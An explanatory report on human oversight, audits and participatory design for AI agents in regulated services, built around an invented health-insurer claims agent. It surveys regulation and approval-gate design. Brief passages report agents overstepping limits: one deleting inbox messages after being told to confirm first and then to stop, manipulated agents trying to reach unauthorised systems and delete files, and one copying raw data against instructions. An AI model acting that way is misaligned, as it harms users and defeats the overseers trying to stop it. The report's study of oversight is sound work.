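# Human oversight, audits and participatory design as safeguards for AI agents in regulated services

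## What are the three safeguards, and what do AI agents change?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans a step, carries it out with software tools, observes the result and repeats. Banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies have begun to give agents work that their staff used to do. They work in regulated domains, where the law sets duties on how they make and record decisions. Proposals for using agents there usually rest on three safeguards: a person who approves or supervises what the agent does, an audit that tests the system, and a design process that includes the people the agent affects.

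Insurance claims are an early use of AI agents. *Aetna reduces claims processing time by more than 20% with AI* (2026), a release from CVS Health, which owns the health insurer Aetna, describes agents that "automate resolutions and recommend next-best actions". The time saving in the title applies to complex claims that need manual review. The trade publication PYMNTS reports in *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* that Allianz Partners used agents to cut claims processing from days to minutes, while people still made the decisions. Most customer-facing agents have narrower jobs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with insurers, financial firms and online marketplaces, describes tightly scoped agents that extract data from submitted documents or answer customers from a standard handbook.

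### The agent's cycle

Reid and colleagues distinguish several parts of an agent. The language model proposes the next step. The software around it, called the harness, turns that proposal into an action and feeds the outcome back to the model. Further software, called the scaffold, supplies tools such as a database search or a payment function, and sometimes a memory. The cycle of planning, acting and observing makes the system an agent. A single prompt with a single answer doesn't qualify, however capable the model. Words like "plan" and "decide" are shorthand here for patterns in the system's outputs and their effects, and don't imply human-like understanding.

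Suppose a health plan member claims the cost of a knee scan. The insurer enters the claim's details into a scoring model, which estimates the chance that the policy covers the scan at, say, 82%. The model only produces this estimate. A claims examiner reads it alongside the file, writes to the clinic if something is missing, and pays or refuses the claim.

An agent with the same claim might start by checking which documents the policy requires. The referral letter is missing, so the agent requests it from the clinic. The letter is dated before the policy began, so the agent searches for previous cover, finds that the member held an older policy with the same insurer, and releases the payment. Nobody wrote these steps in advance, and each one depended on the result of the previous one.

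*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes this as a shift in who makes the decision. A human decides with help from the scoring model, and the main danger is relying on it too heavily. The agent makes routine decisions itself and leaves exceptions to humans, and the main danger is that it takes the wrong action. The two cases can overlap. A score that staff always follow works much like a decision, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision. Still, a score has no effect until someone uses it, whereas an agent can move money before anyone has checked.

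The rest of this report uses the example of an invented health insurer. Its AI claims agent can request records, approve payments and propose denials, but it cannot issue denials.

| What the agent does | Human role | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the policy, the claim and past claims | None at the time | Nothing; no record changes |
| Requests medical records from a clinic | None at the time | The insurer can cancel a pending request, but cannot undo a disclosure |
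| Approves a payment | A supervisor watches the payments and can stop one before the money leaves | The insurer must recover the money |
| Proposes a denial | A claims examiner must approve it before it takes effect | Before approval, an edit; afterwards, an appeal by the member |

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes two properties that vary in this table. Agency is what the system can reach and change. The paper's scale for agency runs from reasoning over supplied text, through read-only access and easily reversible writes such as drafts, to committed actions such as payments. Autonomy is how far the system acts without a person. The claims agent has little autonomy over denials but a good deal over payments, so its payments are near the combination of high agency and high autonomy that Safin and Balta consider hardest to deploy in practice. The claims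 agent therefore has more authority than most of the customer-facing agents that Reid and colleagues found in use.

### What each safeguard is for

A human in the loop must approve an action before the agent takes it, while a human on the loop monitors the agent as it acts and can intervene. Under the causal test Baum and Laux (2026) propose in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a person is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without them, and on the loop if it would continue by default.

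The test is useful because a gate and a switch can look identical from the outside. If the examiner must approve each denial before it goes out, she is a gate. If the denial goes out after 48 hours unless she objects, she is a switch, even though she sees the same file on the same screen. On a day when she is ill, the denials then go out anyway.

Baum and Laux reserve the legal term "human oversight" for the on-the-loop role, and only where the person is prepared and able to intervene effectively. Guidance documents tend to use it for both arrangements, which is more convenient. In either arrangement the person has the same basic tasks, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists as monitoring, deciding and intervening. The roles describe functions, not individuals, so the same examiner may work alongside the agent and also be responsible for catching its mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out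 of the Loop* (2026) finds that current agents build in this double role by asking their own users for approval as they run. These users are expected to prevent harm, authorise consequential actions and supply feedback for training, expectations that the paper traces to aviation, the autonomous weapons debate and machine learning respectively.

In human oversight, a person checks whether a particular action is right, such as an insurer paying or refusing a claim. The law requires this check in several regulated domains. Its value depends on the person resisting automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong.

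An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of a system, its records and its effects against stated criteria. It tests whether the system works as described by its provider, the organisation that supplies it, or its deployer, the organisation that uses it. If the insurer says that its agent pays valid claims within two days and proposes denials only under a written policy clause, an auditor can sample closed cases, run test claims through the agent, and compare the results with what the insurer says. The auditor can also examine the human check. Reid and colleagues describe a related category, assurance activities, which test whether the controls around an agent work, rather than whether the agent itself works.

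In participatory design, workers or affected people influence decisions about a system. Affected people are those whose claim, treatment, credit or benefit depends on the system, whether or not they use it. This safeguard addresses whether they find the system's goals and rules acceptable, such as how many times an agent may ask a sick member for more paperwork, or whether a clinic's silence counts against the patient. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) argues for extending human involvement beyond live operation to requirements, design and governance. Those are the stages at which people set such rules.

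None of the three safeguards can replace another. Suppose the insurer instructs its agent to propose a denial whenever a clinic fails to send records within ten days. An examiner opens one such case, sees that eleven days have passed, and correctly approves the denial under the rule. An auditor checks a thousand cases and finds that the agent applied the rule in nearly all of them. Yet patients of small, understaffed clinics keep losing valid claims because the rule itself is flawed. Conversely, even if members helped write every rule and an audit went well, the agent can still misread the date on one letter.

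### How agents strain all three

AI agents can take too many actions for people to review each one. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and the agent takes 15 actions on each. Spending one minute reviewing each action would take 250 hours a day. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each action "impossible by construction" when an agent works through a long task. That may be a little strong for short tasks, and people could still approve a chosen few actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends this for high-stakes or irreversible steps. But someone has to choose those actions, and the harm may come from the others. For example, a third request for the same document looks trivial in a log, but it may make a member who is ill give up. Participatory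 design has the same problem, because people can only discuss the decisions that the designers recognised as decisions.

Agents also act fast, and a person on the loop is useful only if she notices a problem and intervenes before the action takes effect. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through linked agents faster than anyone can intervene. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), agent failures can do more harm than failures of systems that only produce text for people to read, partly because people lack chances to intervene. Slowing the agent down would not fully solve this, since the supervisor would still need what *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes as a signal that separates a bad action from an unusual one. For example, a very large payment may be correct if it is for a rare operation, while a wrong payment for a routine scan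 looks like every other payment that day.

Some effects are also hard to reverse. Safin and Balta point out that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorised it, so an examiner's approval does not make a mistaken denial any easier to undo. If the patient delayed treatment because of the denial, a successful appeal restores the money but not the lost time. An audit of closed cases comes even later. It can change how the agent handles future claims, but the decisions it reviews have already taken effect.

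Audits have a further problem, which is that the thing under examination keeps changing. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write the unit of analysis as

$$S = (M, H, E, U)$$

where M is the model, H the harness (in which they include tool definitions, memory and credential handling), E the environment in which the agent acts, and U the user or institution that delegates authority to it. A change to the available commands can alter what the agent does even if the model stays exactly the same. So an audit of the claims agent in March is evidence about the March configuration. If the insurer adds a tool in April that lets the agent amend a member's file, or a supplier replaces the model, the March result may or may not carry over, and someone has to find out. Guidance has had to move quickly as well. IMDA published its framework in January 2026 and revised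 it on 20 May, with new material on third-party agents among other things, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports.

The last difficulty is that errors travel. When a scoring model misreads a field, the result is one bad score. When an agent misreads a date at step two, it plans step three on the wrong date, and everything after that may be perfectly logical and wrong. A toy calculation gives the scale. If each of 15 steps has a 98% chance of being right, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

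$$0.98^{15} \approx 0.74$$

so about one claim in four contains a mistake somewhere. Real agents depart from this in both directions. Observing results gives the agent a chance to notice a slip and repair it, and many slips don't matter. On the other hand, Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Public evidence from deployed multi-agent systems remains thin, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges.

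The denial on the examiner's screen may look sound because the flaw lies eight steps back. The auditor therefore needs a record of the agent's actions as well as the final outcomes, and that record must come from a source other than the agent's own summary. Zhu and Cai count a result as verifiable only if evidence outside the model's account can confirm it. For the claims agent, that evidence would be the bank's ledger and the clinic's correspondence.

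Participatory design has a related problem, because an agent may not interpret an instruction at runtime as the people who wrote it intended. Reid and colleagues treat this gap as a risk factor in its own right. Members and their insurer might agree that the agent should "make reasonable efforts" to get missing records before it proposes a denial. What counts as reasonable would then depend on how the model interprets the phrase in each case, which could change with the next update. Because one specification can drive thousands of simultaneous copies, a bad interpretation repeats across every claim the clause applies to, whereas human examiners would have disagreed with one another.

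### What counts as trustworthy

The safeguards should be judged by whether they make a system more trustworthy, meaning more deserving of reliance, and not by how much people trust it. Safin and Balta cite work by Diebel and colleagues in which people saw the process as less fair when decisions were fully delegated to AI than when a human stayed jointly involved. An insurer could exploit this by adding an examiner who approves every AI decision. Members might then feel better treated even though no wrong denial had been corrected.

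*International AI Safety Report 2026* defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. Reliability in this sense is also too narrow a standard, because an insurer might intend something unlawful.

Trustworthiness in the sense needed for judging safeguards has four measurable parts. Errors come first, and the wrong payments need a separate count from the wrong denials, because the insurer bears the one and the patient the other. For denials, the natural measure is

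$$W = \frac{\text{valid claims that the insurer denied}}{\text{all valid claims}}$$

Disparities are differences in such rates between groups of people. Legal compliance is the share of cases in which the insurer met its duties, for instance on notice, deadlines and records. The means to contest a decision can be measured by whether a member who is denied learns the reason, can reach a person with the authority to change the decision, and gets a wrong decision corrected, and by how long that takes. Zhu and Cai account for contestation by placing affected people outside U in their formula. These people live with the consequences without having delegated anything, so they need their own channels for notice, contestation and remedy.

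An average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose the insurer receives 9,000 valid claims in a month and wrongly denies 180 of them, so W is 2%. If patients of large hospitals file 7,200 of those claims and receive 108 wrong denials, their rate is 1.5%. Patients of small clinics file the other 1,800 and receive 72 wrong denials, a rate of 4%. A safeguard that halved only the large-hospital rate would reduce total wrong denials by 30% but widen the disparity between the two groups.

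Someone also has to establish which claims were valid. Successful appeals are the cheapest source of evidence, but they leave out everyone who never appealed. Independent examiners can produce a better estimate by re-deciding a random sample of closed cases without seeing the agent's conclusion. This is slow and costs money, and people would still dispute borderline claims, but it allows a fair comparison of the same agent with and without a safeguard.

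## What do regulators require of human oversight?

Most legal duties of human oversight specify who must oversee a system and what powers that person must have. Few require an organisation to show that its reviewers catch mistakes, for instance by re-deciding a sample of closed claims. Some oversight practices are backed by fines, while others are voluntary, though a regulator may later treat them as the norm.

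### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, applies its main oversight duties only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as CV-sorting software, robot-assisted surgery and credit scoring that denies someone a loan. Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses outside regulated products, also covers eligibility for public benefits and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

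Article 14 sets out the provider's part. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and the context of use. It can build those measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. In either case, and as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to:

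- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Some of these requirements are harder to meet for an agent than for a scoring model. Because an agent can move money before anyone checks, its provider would have to build in a delay or a spending limit for the power to reverse its decisions to be useful. The provider also has to design a safe way to stop the agent. If a supervisor halts the claims agent while it waits for a clinic's records, someone must take over the open claims, or members will wait for decisions that nobody is preparing.

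Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. An examiner who needs her manager's permission to reject the agent's proposals would lack the required authority. The Act sets no limit on her caseload, although "support" could plausibly include enough time. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. With some exceptions, two competent people must each verify a match before anyone acts on it.

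A deployer can also take on the provider's duties. According to the law blog Data Protection Report (2026), this happens when an organisation creates an agent for a high-risk purpose or uses a general-purpose tool for one. A health insurer that builds a pricing agent from a purchased language model would therefore have to design the oversight under Article 14 and staff it under Article 26.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

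In draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, the European Commission takes the view that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is classified as high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Article 6(3) does exempt some systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person's assessment. Data Protection Report notes that the kind of human involvement can help to show that a system fits the exemption, but isn't enough by itself. A system that profiles people stays high-risk even if it meets one of the exemption's conditions.

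The draft also covers agents that work together, which the Commission would assess as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a customer. Mondaq explains that this rule aims to prevent circumvention. For example, an insurer might divide its pricing between an agent that extracts a customer's medical history, another that summarises it and a third that calculates a premium, then argue that the first two only do clerical work. If all three count as one system, a reviewer who sees only the final premium can't properly oversee it.

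The Commission took comments on the May draft until 23 June 2026, so the treatment of linked agents could still change. Even final guidelines would only give the Commission's reading of the Act, and the Court of Justice could read it differently.

The hypothetical insurer's claims agent, which proposes to refuse a member's knee scan, may fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules unless the insurer runs a public benefit on behalf of an authority. Annex III of the Act covers pricing and risk assessment in health insurance but doesn't mention claims. For a privately insured member in the EU, data protection law may matter more.

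### When a human's part is too slight to count

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An insurer may base such a decision on health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and must have suitable safeguards in either case.

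In guidelines they revised in 2018, EU data protection authorities said that an organisation can't stop a decision from being "solely" automated just by putting an employee at the end of the process. The human part must be meaningful, which means that the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data, rather than simply forwarding the result.

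The Court of Justice's December 2023 judgment in *SCHUFA* concerned a decision that two organisations shared. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA disclosed only the score and the general method, partly on the ground that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

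The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation and the lender generally wouldn't have the information.

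The ruling gives no percentage at which strong reliance begins, and it concerned a score that one organisation sent to another. Applying it to an agent and an examiner inside the same insurer is a modest inference. Suppose the insurer's examiners approve 995 of every 1,000 denials that the agent proposes. A member could argue that the agent makes the decisions. The insurer could reply that the agent is nearly always right and that its examiners agree with it for good reason. The approval rate is consistent with both arguments, so a court would have to look at what the examiners do, including whether they open the file and whether they are free to reject the agent's proposal.

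UK law now states the test more directly. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. But the Act doesn't define "meaningful" in terms of minutes or cases, so UK insurers face much the same uncertainty as German ones.

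### Financial regulators prefer guidance

Financial regulators have mostly avoided new rules. On 15 October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published 12 voluntary practices, the tenth of which is human oversight. The June consultation draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes meaningful oversight as requiring "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The inclusion of incentive is unusual. The AI Act expects overseers to stay aware of automation bias, whereas the FSB draft asks firms to reward the quality of overseers' decisions. That matters if an insurer pays or promotes its examiners for the number of files they close.

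The draft sets out several forms of oversight, from human approval of every decision to a "kill switch" that halts the system. It gives approving a health insurance claim as an example of a decision suited to human approval each time, because accuracy may matter more than speed. By that standard, the invented insurer is too permissive, since its agent approves payments while a supervisor only watches. The insurer could argue that wrongly paying a claim hurts the member less than wrongly refusing one, though the member still bears some of the cost if the insurer later demands the money back.

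For agents, the FSB draft becomes more specific:

- Firms define which actions are off limits and which need approval, such as high-risk actions or steps outside the agent's original scope.
- Payments above a set value need human approval or authorisation by two people.
- Firms record the agent's intermediate steps and the tools and data it uses, which can reveal, for example, that it is reading more customer records than the task requires.
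- Firms investigate reviewers who approve everything, and also those who override the agent so often that something must be wrong with it.

The FSB's final version is firmer. According to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, it adds that more intensive oversight is critical in higher-risk uses and that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that they don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. A manager can often rely on a new employee to ask when an instruction seems odd, but an agent may carry on, so the firm has to define when the agent must stop.

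In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms treat their customers. Its *AI in financial services* (19 October 2026) collects good and poor practice from its supervision and from firms' tests in its AI Lab, but adds no new rules. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* lists what the regulator counts as good practice, including trained oversight functions, clear escalation routes (ways of passing a case from the system to a person), and human oversight that is more than box-ticking. The paper also describes firms that deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When problems emerged, staff had no clear way to raise them or challenge decisions.

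Existing law strengthens the FCA's guidance by making particular people answerable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, the FCA can act against a senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees each AI model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for its deployment. These will often be different people, such as an examiner who sees hundreds of claims but may have no say over staffing, and a senior manager who may never see a claim.

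In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that completed all the questions had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and execute, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The sample doesn't represent the whole sector. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, presented the October paper in a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). Legal 500 reports that she confirmed the FCA's rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. A wrong payment that a human supervisor stops in time could then become evidence about the agent, if it is serious enough to report. In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) added separate expectations for agentic products, which apply to technology providers and social media platforms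 as well as financial firms.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, consulted in November 2025 on similar AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions. The proposal would make boards and senior managers responsible for AI risk and have firms apply controls, including human oversight, throughout a system's life and in proportion to its risk. Singapore also has the IMDA framework, which covers agents in every sector. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which sets standards for securities markets, published an AI toolkit in May 2026. Like the FSB's practices, it does not bind firms directly.

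US banking regulators' model-risk guidance of April 2026, which covers how banks test and control the models they rely on, excludes agentic AI. Banks must still operate safely and obey consumer law when they use agents, but they lack a specific account of what supervisors expect. The regulators' 2011 guidance could fill part of this gap. It called for "effective challenge" of models by informed, objective people, and said this depends on incentives, competence and influence, which are close to the FSB's incentive, ability and authority. However, it mainly concerned experts who review a model, not employees who review an agent's actions one after another.

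### Health rules name the professional

Health regulators rely more on professional qualifications. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued revised guidance on clinical decision-support software in January 2026. Federal law excludes this software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it supports a health professional's decision and lets her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

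Under the US exclusion, the opportunity for review helps take software outside device regulation, whereas under the EU's AI Act, having a reviewer does not remove high-risk status. The US condition concerns the software's intended use and design, so a hospital doesn't have to show that its doctors read the explanations. The FDA also considers time, because a clinician in an emergency is unlikely to have enough of it to review the basis of a recommendation. An agent that orders a test by itself would fit the exclusion poorly, since the exclusion is meant for software that supports a professional.

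California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, comes closest to the insurer's case. It governs how health plans and insurers use AI to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issue, may decide whether care is medically necessary, and must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

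If the invented insurer's agent proposes to refuse the knee scan because the member's policy had lapsed, the law would still let a claims examiner without clinical training decide. If the agent proposes to refuse it as medically unnecessary, the insurer would need a professional who understands knee injuries to decide. The ban on delay also matters because an agent that keeps asking a clinic for more evidence of medical necessity may hold up treatment without ever proposing a denial. An approval gate placed only on denials would miss this.

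Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans, similarly require a physician or other health professional with suitable expertise to review any denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. Neither these rules nor SB 1120 sets a minimum time for the review, so a qualified physician can still approve a denial quickly.

### What the rules demand of the reviewer

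| Text | Who oversees | Competence | Authority | Time | Proof that oversight works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People whom the deployer assigns | Required, with training | Required, including override and stop | No minimum | No required measure of reviewers' performance |
| GDPR, Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Someone who can change the decision | Expected | Expected | No minimum | A record of the human's part |
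| FSB draft practices (voluntary) | Staff whom the firm documents for each stage | Ability to assess outputs | Expected, with incentives | No minimum | Firms assess their overseers |
| FCA paper and existing UK rules | Accountable senior managers and trained overseers | Expected | Clear escalation routes | No minimum | Monitoring and records, with no set measure |
| SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other professional | Specific to the clinical issue | Sole power to decide medical necessity | No minimum | Periodic review of the tool |
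| FDA guidance | The clinician who uses the software | Assumed | Assumed | Counts against software for urgent decisions | None for the clinician |

Regulators most often require human reviewers to have competence and authority, which are fairly easy to document with a training certificate and a job description. A regulator who checks only these qualifications would miss whether reviewers have enough time. For example, an examiner who must clear 120 proposed denials in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, even if she has the right training and full power to refuse them. If half of those cases need a ten-minute reading of the medical file, they alone would take ten hours.

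Regulators' requirements are weakest on proof that the oversight works. The FSB draft at least calls on firms to assess their overseers and look for rubber-stamping, but a high approval rate is little evidence of rubber-stamping when the agent is good. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 denials in a month and 20 of them are wrong. An examiner who catches all 20 approves 98% of the proposals, while one who approves everything without opening a file approves 100%. If the agent improves until only two denials are wrong, the careful examiner approves 99.8%, and the approval rate makes the two examiners very hard to tell apart.

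The insurer could tell the careful examiner from the careless one by seeding errors, or adding known mistakes to the cases they review. If it adds 50 wrong denials to the month's queue, the careful examiner should catch most of them and the careless one none. The insurer would have to make sure that no seeded denial reached a member. None of the rules in the table specifies such a test.

### Flexible principles or binding tests

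The main reason regulators give for flexible principles is that firms use AI for very different things. In its draft, the FSB expects stronger practices from large, highly connected institutions and lighter ones where little is at stake. A single rule for a chatbot that gives out branch opening hours and an agent that moves customers' savings would be too strict for the chatbot or too weak for the agent. The FCA also thinks it already has suitable powers. BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) reports that Rusu told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the regulator did not intend to introduce "prescriptive AI rules". The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the committee in October 2026 that making full use of existing powers came first.

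Speed is another reason. The FSB abandoned the "synthetic employees" idea four months after proposing it, which would have been much harder if the phrase had been in a statute. Binding tests also need technical standards, which take time to develop. When the Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026, most of the European standards for AI Act compliance were still in preparation, according to Data Protection Report. A badly chosen test can also do harm. For example, if the law required four minutes per file, an examiner could leave each file open that long while doing something else.

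One argument for binding tests is that firms can neglect oversight under general rules. The firms that the FCA criticised were already subject to its general rules on governance, yet some deployed tools before dealing with responsibility for them. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* reports that the regulator sees governance as an area where many firms under-invest. Insurers also have a financial reason to limit their review of denials, because careful review costs money and every wrong denial it finds costs more. Competition and concern for reputation encourage careful review, but members can rarely compare insurers by their wrong denials.

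Finance Watch, a European public-interest group, raised a different objection in its response to the FSB. It argues that human intervention becomes impractical or even impossible when people can't analyse how a system reached its output. If so, a firm could appoint a competent person with full authority and still have no effective oversight. The objection is strongest for outputs that a reviewer can't check independently, such as a predicted risk of illness, and weaker for the claims agent's dates and documents, which an examiner can compare with the original file.

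Testing can also expose problems that a policy document would not. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports an FSB case study in which a large life insurer's tests showed that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. The insurer was testing the agents and not their human supervisors, but the same reasoning applies to supervisors, because a firm that has never tested them does not know how many errors they miss.

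Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* suggests that supervisors may come to use voluntary practices to judge whether firms meet their existing obligations. Firms would then lose some flexibility without gaining the clarity of a rule, because nobody has stated how much they must do to meet the expectation.

A regulator could find out how well examiners ordinarily perform before setting a minimum standard. It could require each insurer to test its examiners with deliberately planted errors and report the share they catch, along with their caseload, while leaving the design of the review to the insurer. The regulator would need some control over the test, because a small firm with few denials would get noisy results and an insurer might plant errors that are too easy to spot.

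## How is a human checkpoint built into an agent's work?

A human checkpoint needs a reviewer and software that stops the agent's proposed action, shows her the evidence, and carries out exactly what she decides. The approval gate is the point in the workflow where the software holds the action until she decides.

### One claim, step by step

Suppose a member of the invented health insurer claims $900 for a knee scan, and the referral letter is missing. The agent emails the clinic twice at an address the clinic no longer uses, gets no answer, and prepares to propose a denial under the policy clause that requires a referral.

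The first control is the insurer's limit on the agent's permissions, set before the agent opens the file. Safin and Balta distinguish choosing which tools an agent has from fencing a tool, which means restricting the targets or values it accepts. A fenced payment tool could reject any sum above the policy's limit. The tool enforces the limit, so it holds even if the model submits a larger sum.

An instruction in the agent's prompt gives much weaker protection than a fixed technical limit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. IMDA recommends fixed technical limits where possible and gives the example of Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong that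 uses an agent for payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms.

The claims agent now proposes the denial only as a draft. In this design, which Safin and Balta call write staging, a pending layer sits between the agent and the official record, and the record doesn't change until someone commits the draft.

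A risk rule then determines whether a person must review the draft. The insurer's rule sends every denial to an examiner, whatever the agent's confidence. Safin and Balta call a fixed pause like this a checkpoint, as opposed to an escalation, which the agent itself starts, for instance because two documents conflict. Escalation would probably fail here because the agent has two unanswered emails, a clear policy clause and no conflicting documents.

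The gate holds the draft and adds it to an examiner's queue. IMDA suggests blocking the action by default if no examiner is available, which here leaves the claim open. That is safer than sending the denial, but the member hasn't been paid, so the gate also needs a deadline after which another examiner takes the case.

How well the examiner can check the draft depends heavily on what her screen shows. If it shows only "Deny: no referral received", the denial looks correct. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send it. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the fault becomes visible only when someone connects the file to the earlier copying step.

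Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests. Volunteers approved 55% of the harmful requests when the screen showed a short description of the action, and 32.5% when it showed the user's original instruction and a full log in time order. Another screen gave the same facts as the log but arranged them around the combined effect of the agent's steps, and volunteers approved 24.2%. The benefit of this arrangement is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. Half of the requests in the study were harmful, a far higher share than a claims desk would normally see.

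For the knee scan, a screen on this model would show the text of the referral clause, the exact letter the member would receive, and a note that the clinic has not answered two emails to a particular address. Each statement would link to its source, such as the mail server's delivery record. IMDA advises keeping requests short, and this screen can do so as long as the evidence is one click away. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could produce the automation bias it was supposed to prevent, and they want summaries to show when evidence is missing.

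The examiner opens the delivery record and finds that the second email bounced. What she can do next depends on the software. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which a reviewer can approve an action, reject it, or edit its details before approving it, and others in which she can attach comments. If the insurer's software lets her edit, she replaces the denial with a request to the clinic's current address. If she can only approve or reject, she has to reject the draft and hope that the agent's next attempt is better.

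The software must then execute the version she approved. Hossain and colleagues bind approval to the exact action and check again if its details change after the review. Approval of a denial should likewise lapse if the referral arrives before the letter goes out. The software can also fail to carry out an action that was approved. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test on 100 retail cases, each run once with approval and once with rejection. One model, GPT-6.1-Sol, carried out none of the rejected actions but completed only 96 of the 100 approved ones. At the insurer, a failure like this might leave a member waiting for a payment that an examiner had already approved.

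The log entry records the proposal, the evidence on the screen, the examiner's name, her decision and the executed action, all of which an auditor may need later. Finally, the insurer needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. In *Governing agentic intelligence in regulated financial environments*, Khuperkar argues that AI should never write directly to a firm's core systems, and should instead propose actions through a layer that the firm controls. This is an opinion piece by the head of an AI vendor, but the engineering point is sound. The insurer could switch off denials at that layer within seconds, without retraining the model.

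### Sorting the agent's actions

The insurer can't send every action to a person for approval, so it needs rules for choosing which ones to send. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has chosen to control. For the claims agent, the useful criteria are the money at risk, whether the insurer can undo the action, its effect on a person, and how uncertain the case is.

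The money at risk is the easiest to put into a rule. Let $A$ be the amount of a payment, $p$ the chance that it is wrong, $u$ the share of a wrong payment that the insurer can't recover, $d$ the chance that an examiner catches the error, and $c$ the cost of a review. Review saves more than it costs when

$$A > \frac{c}{d \, p \, u}$$

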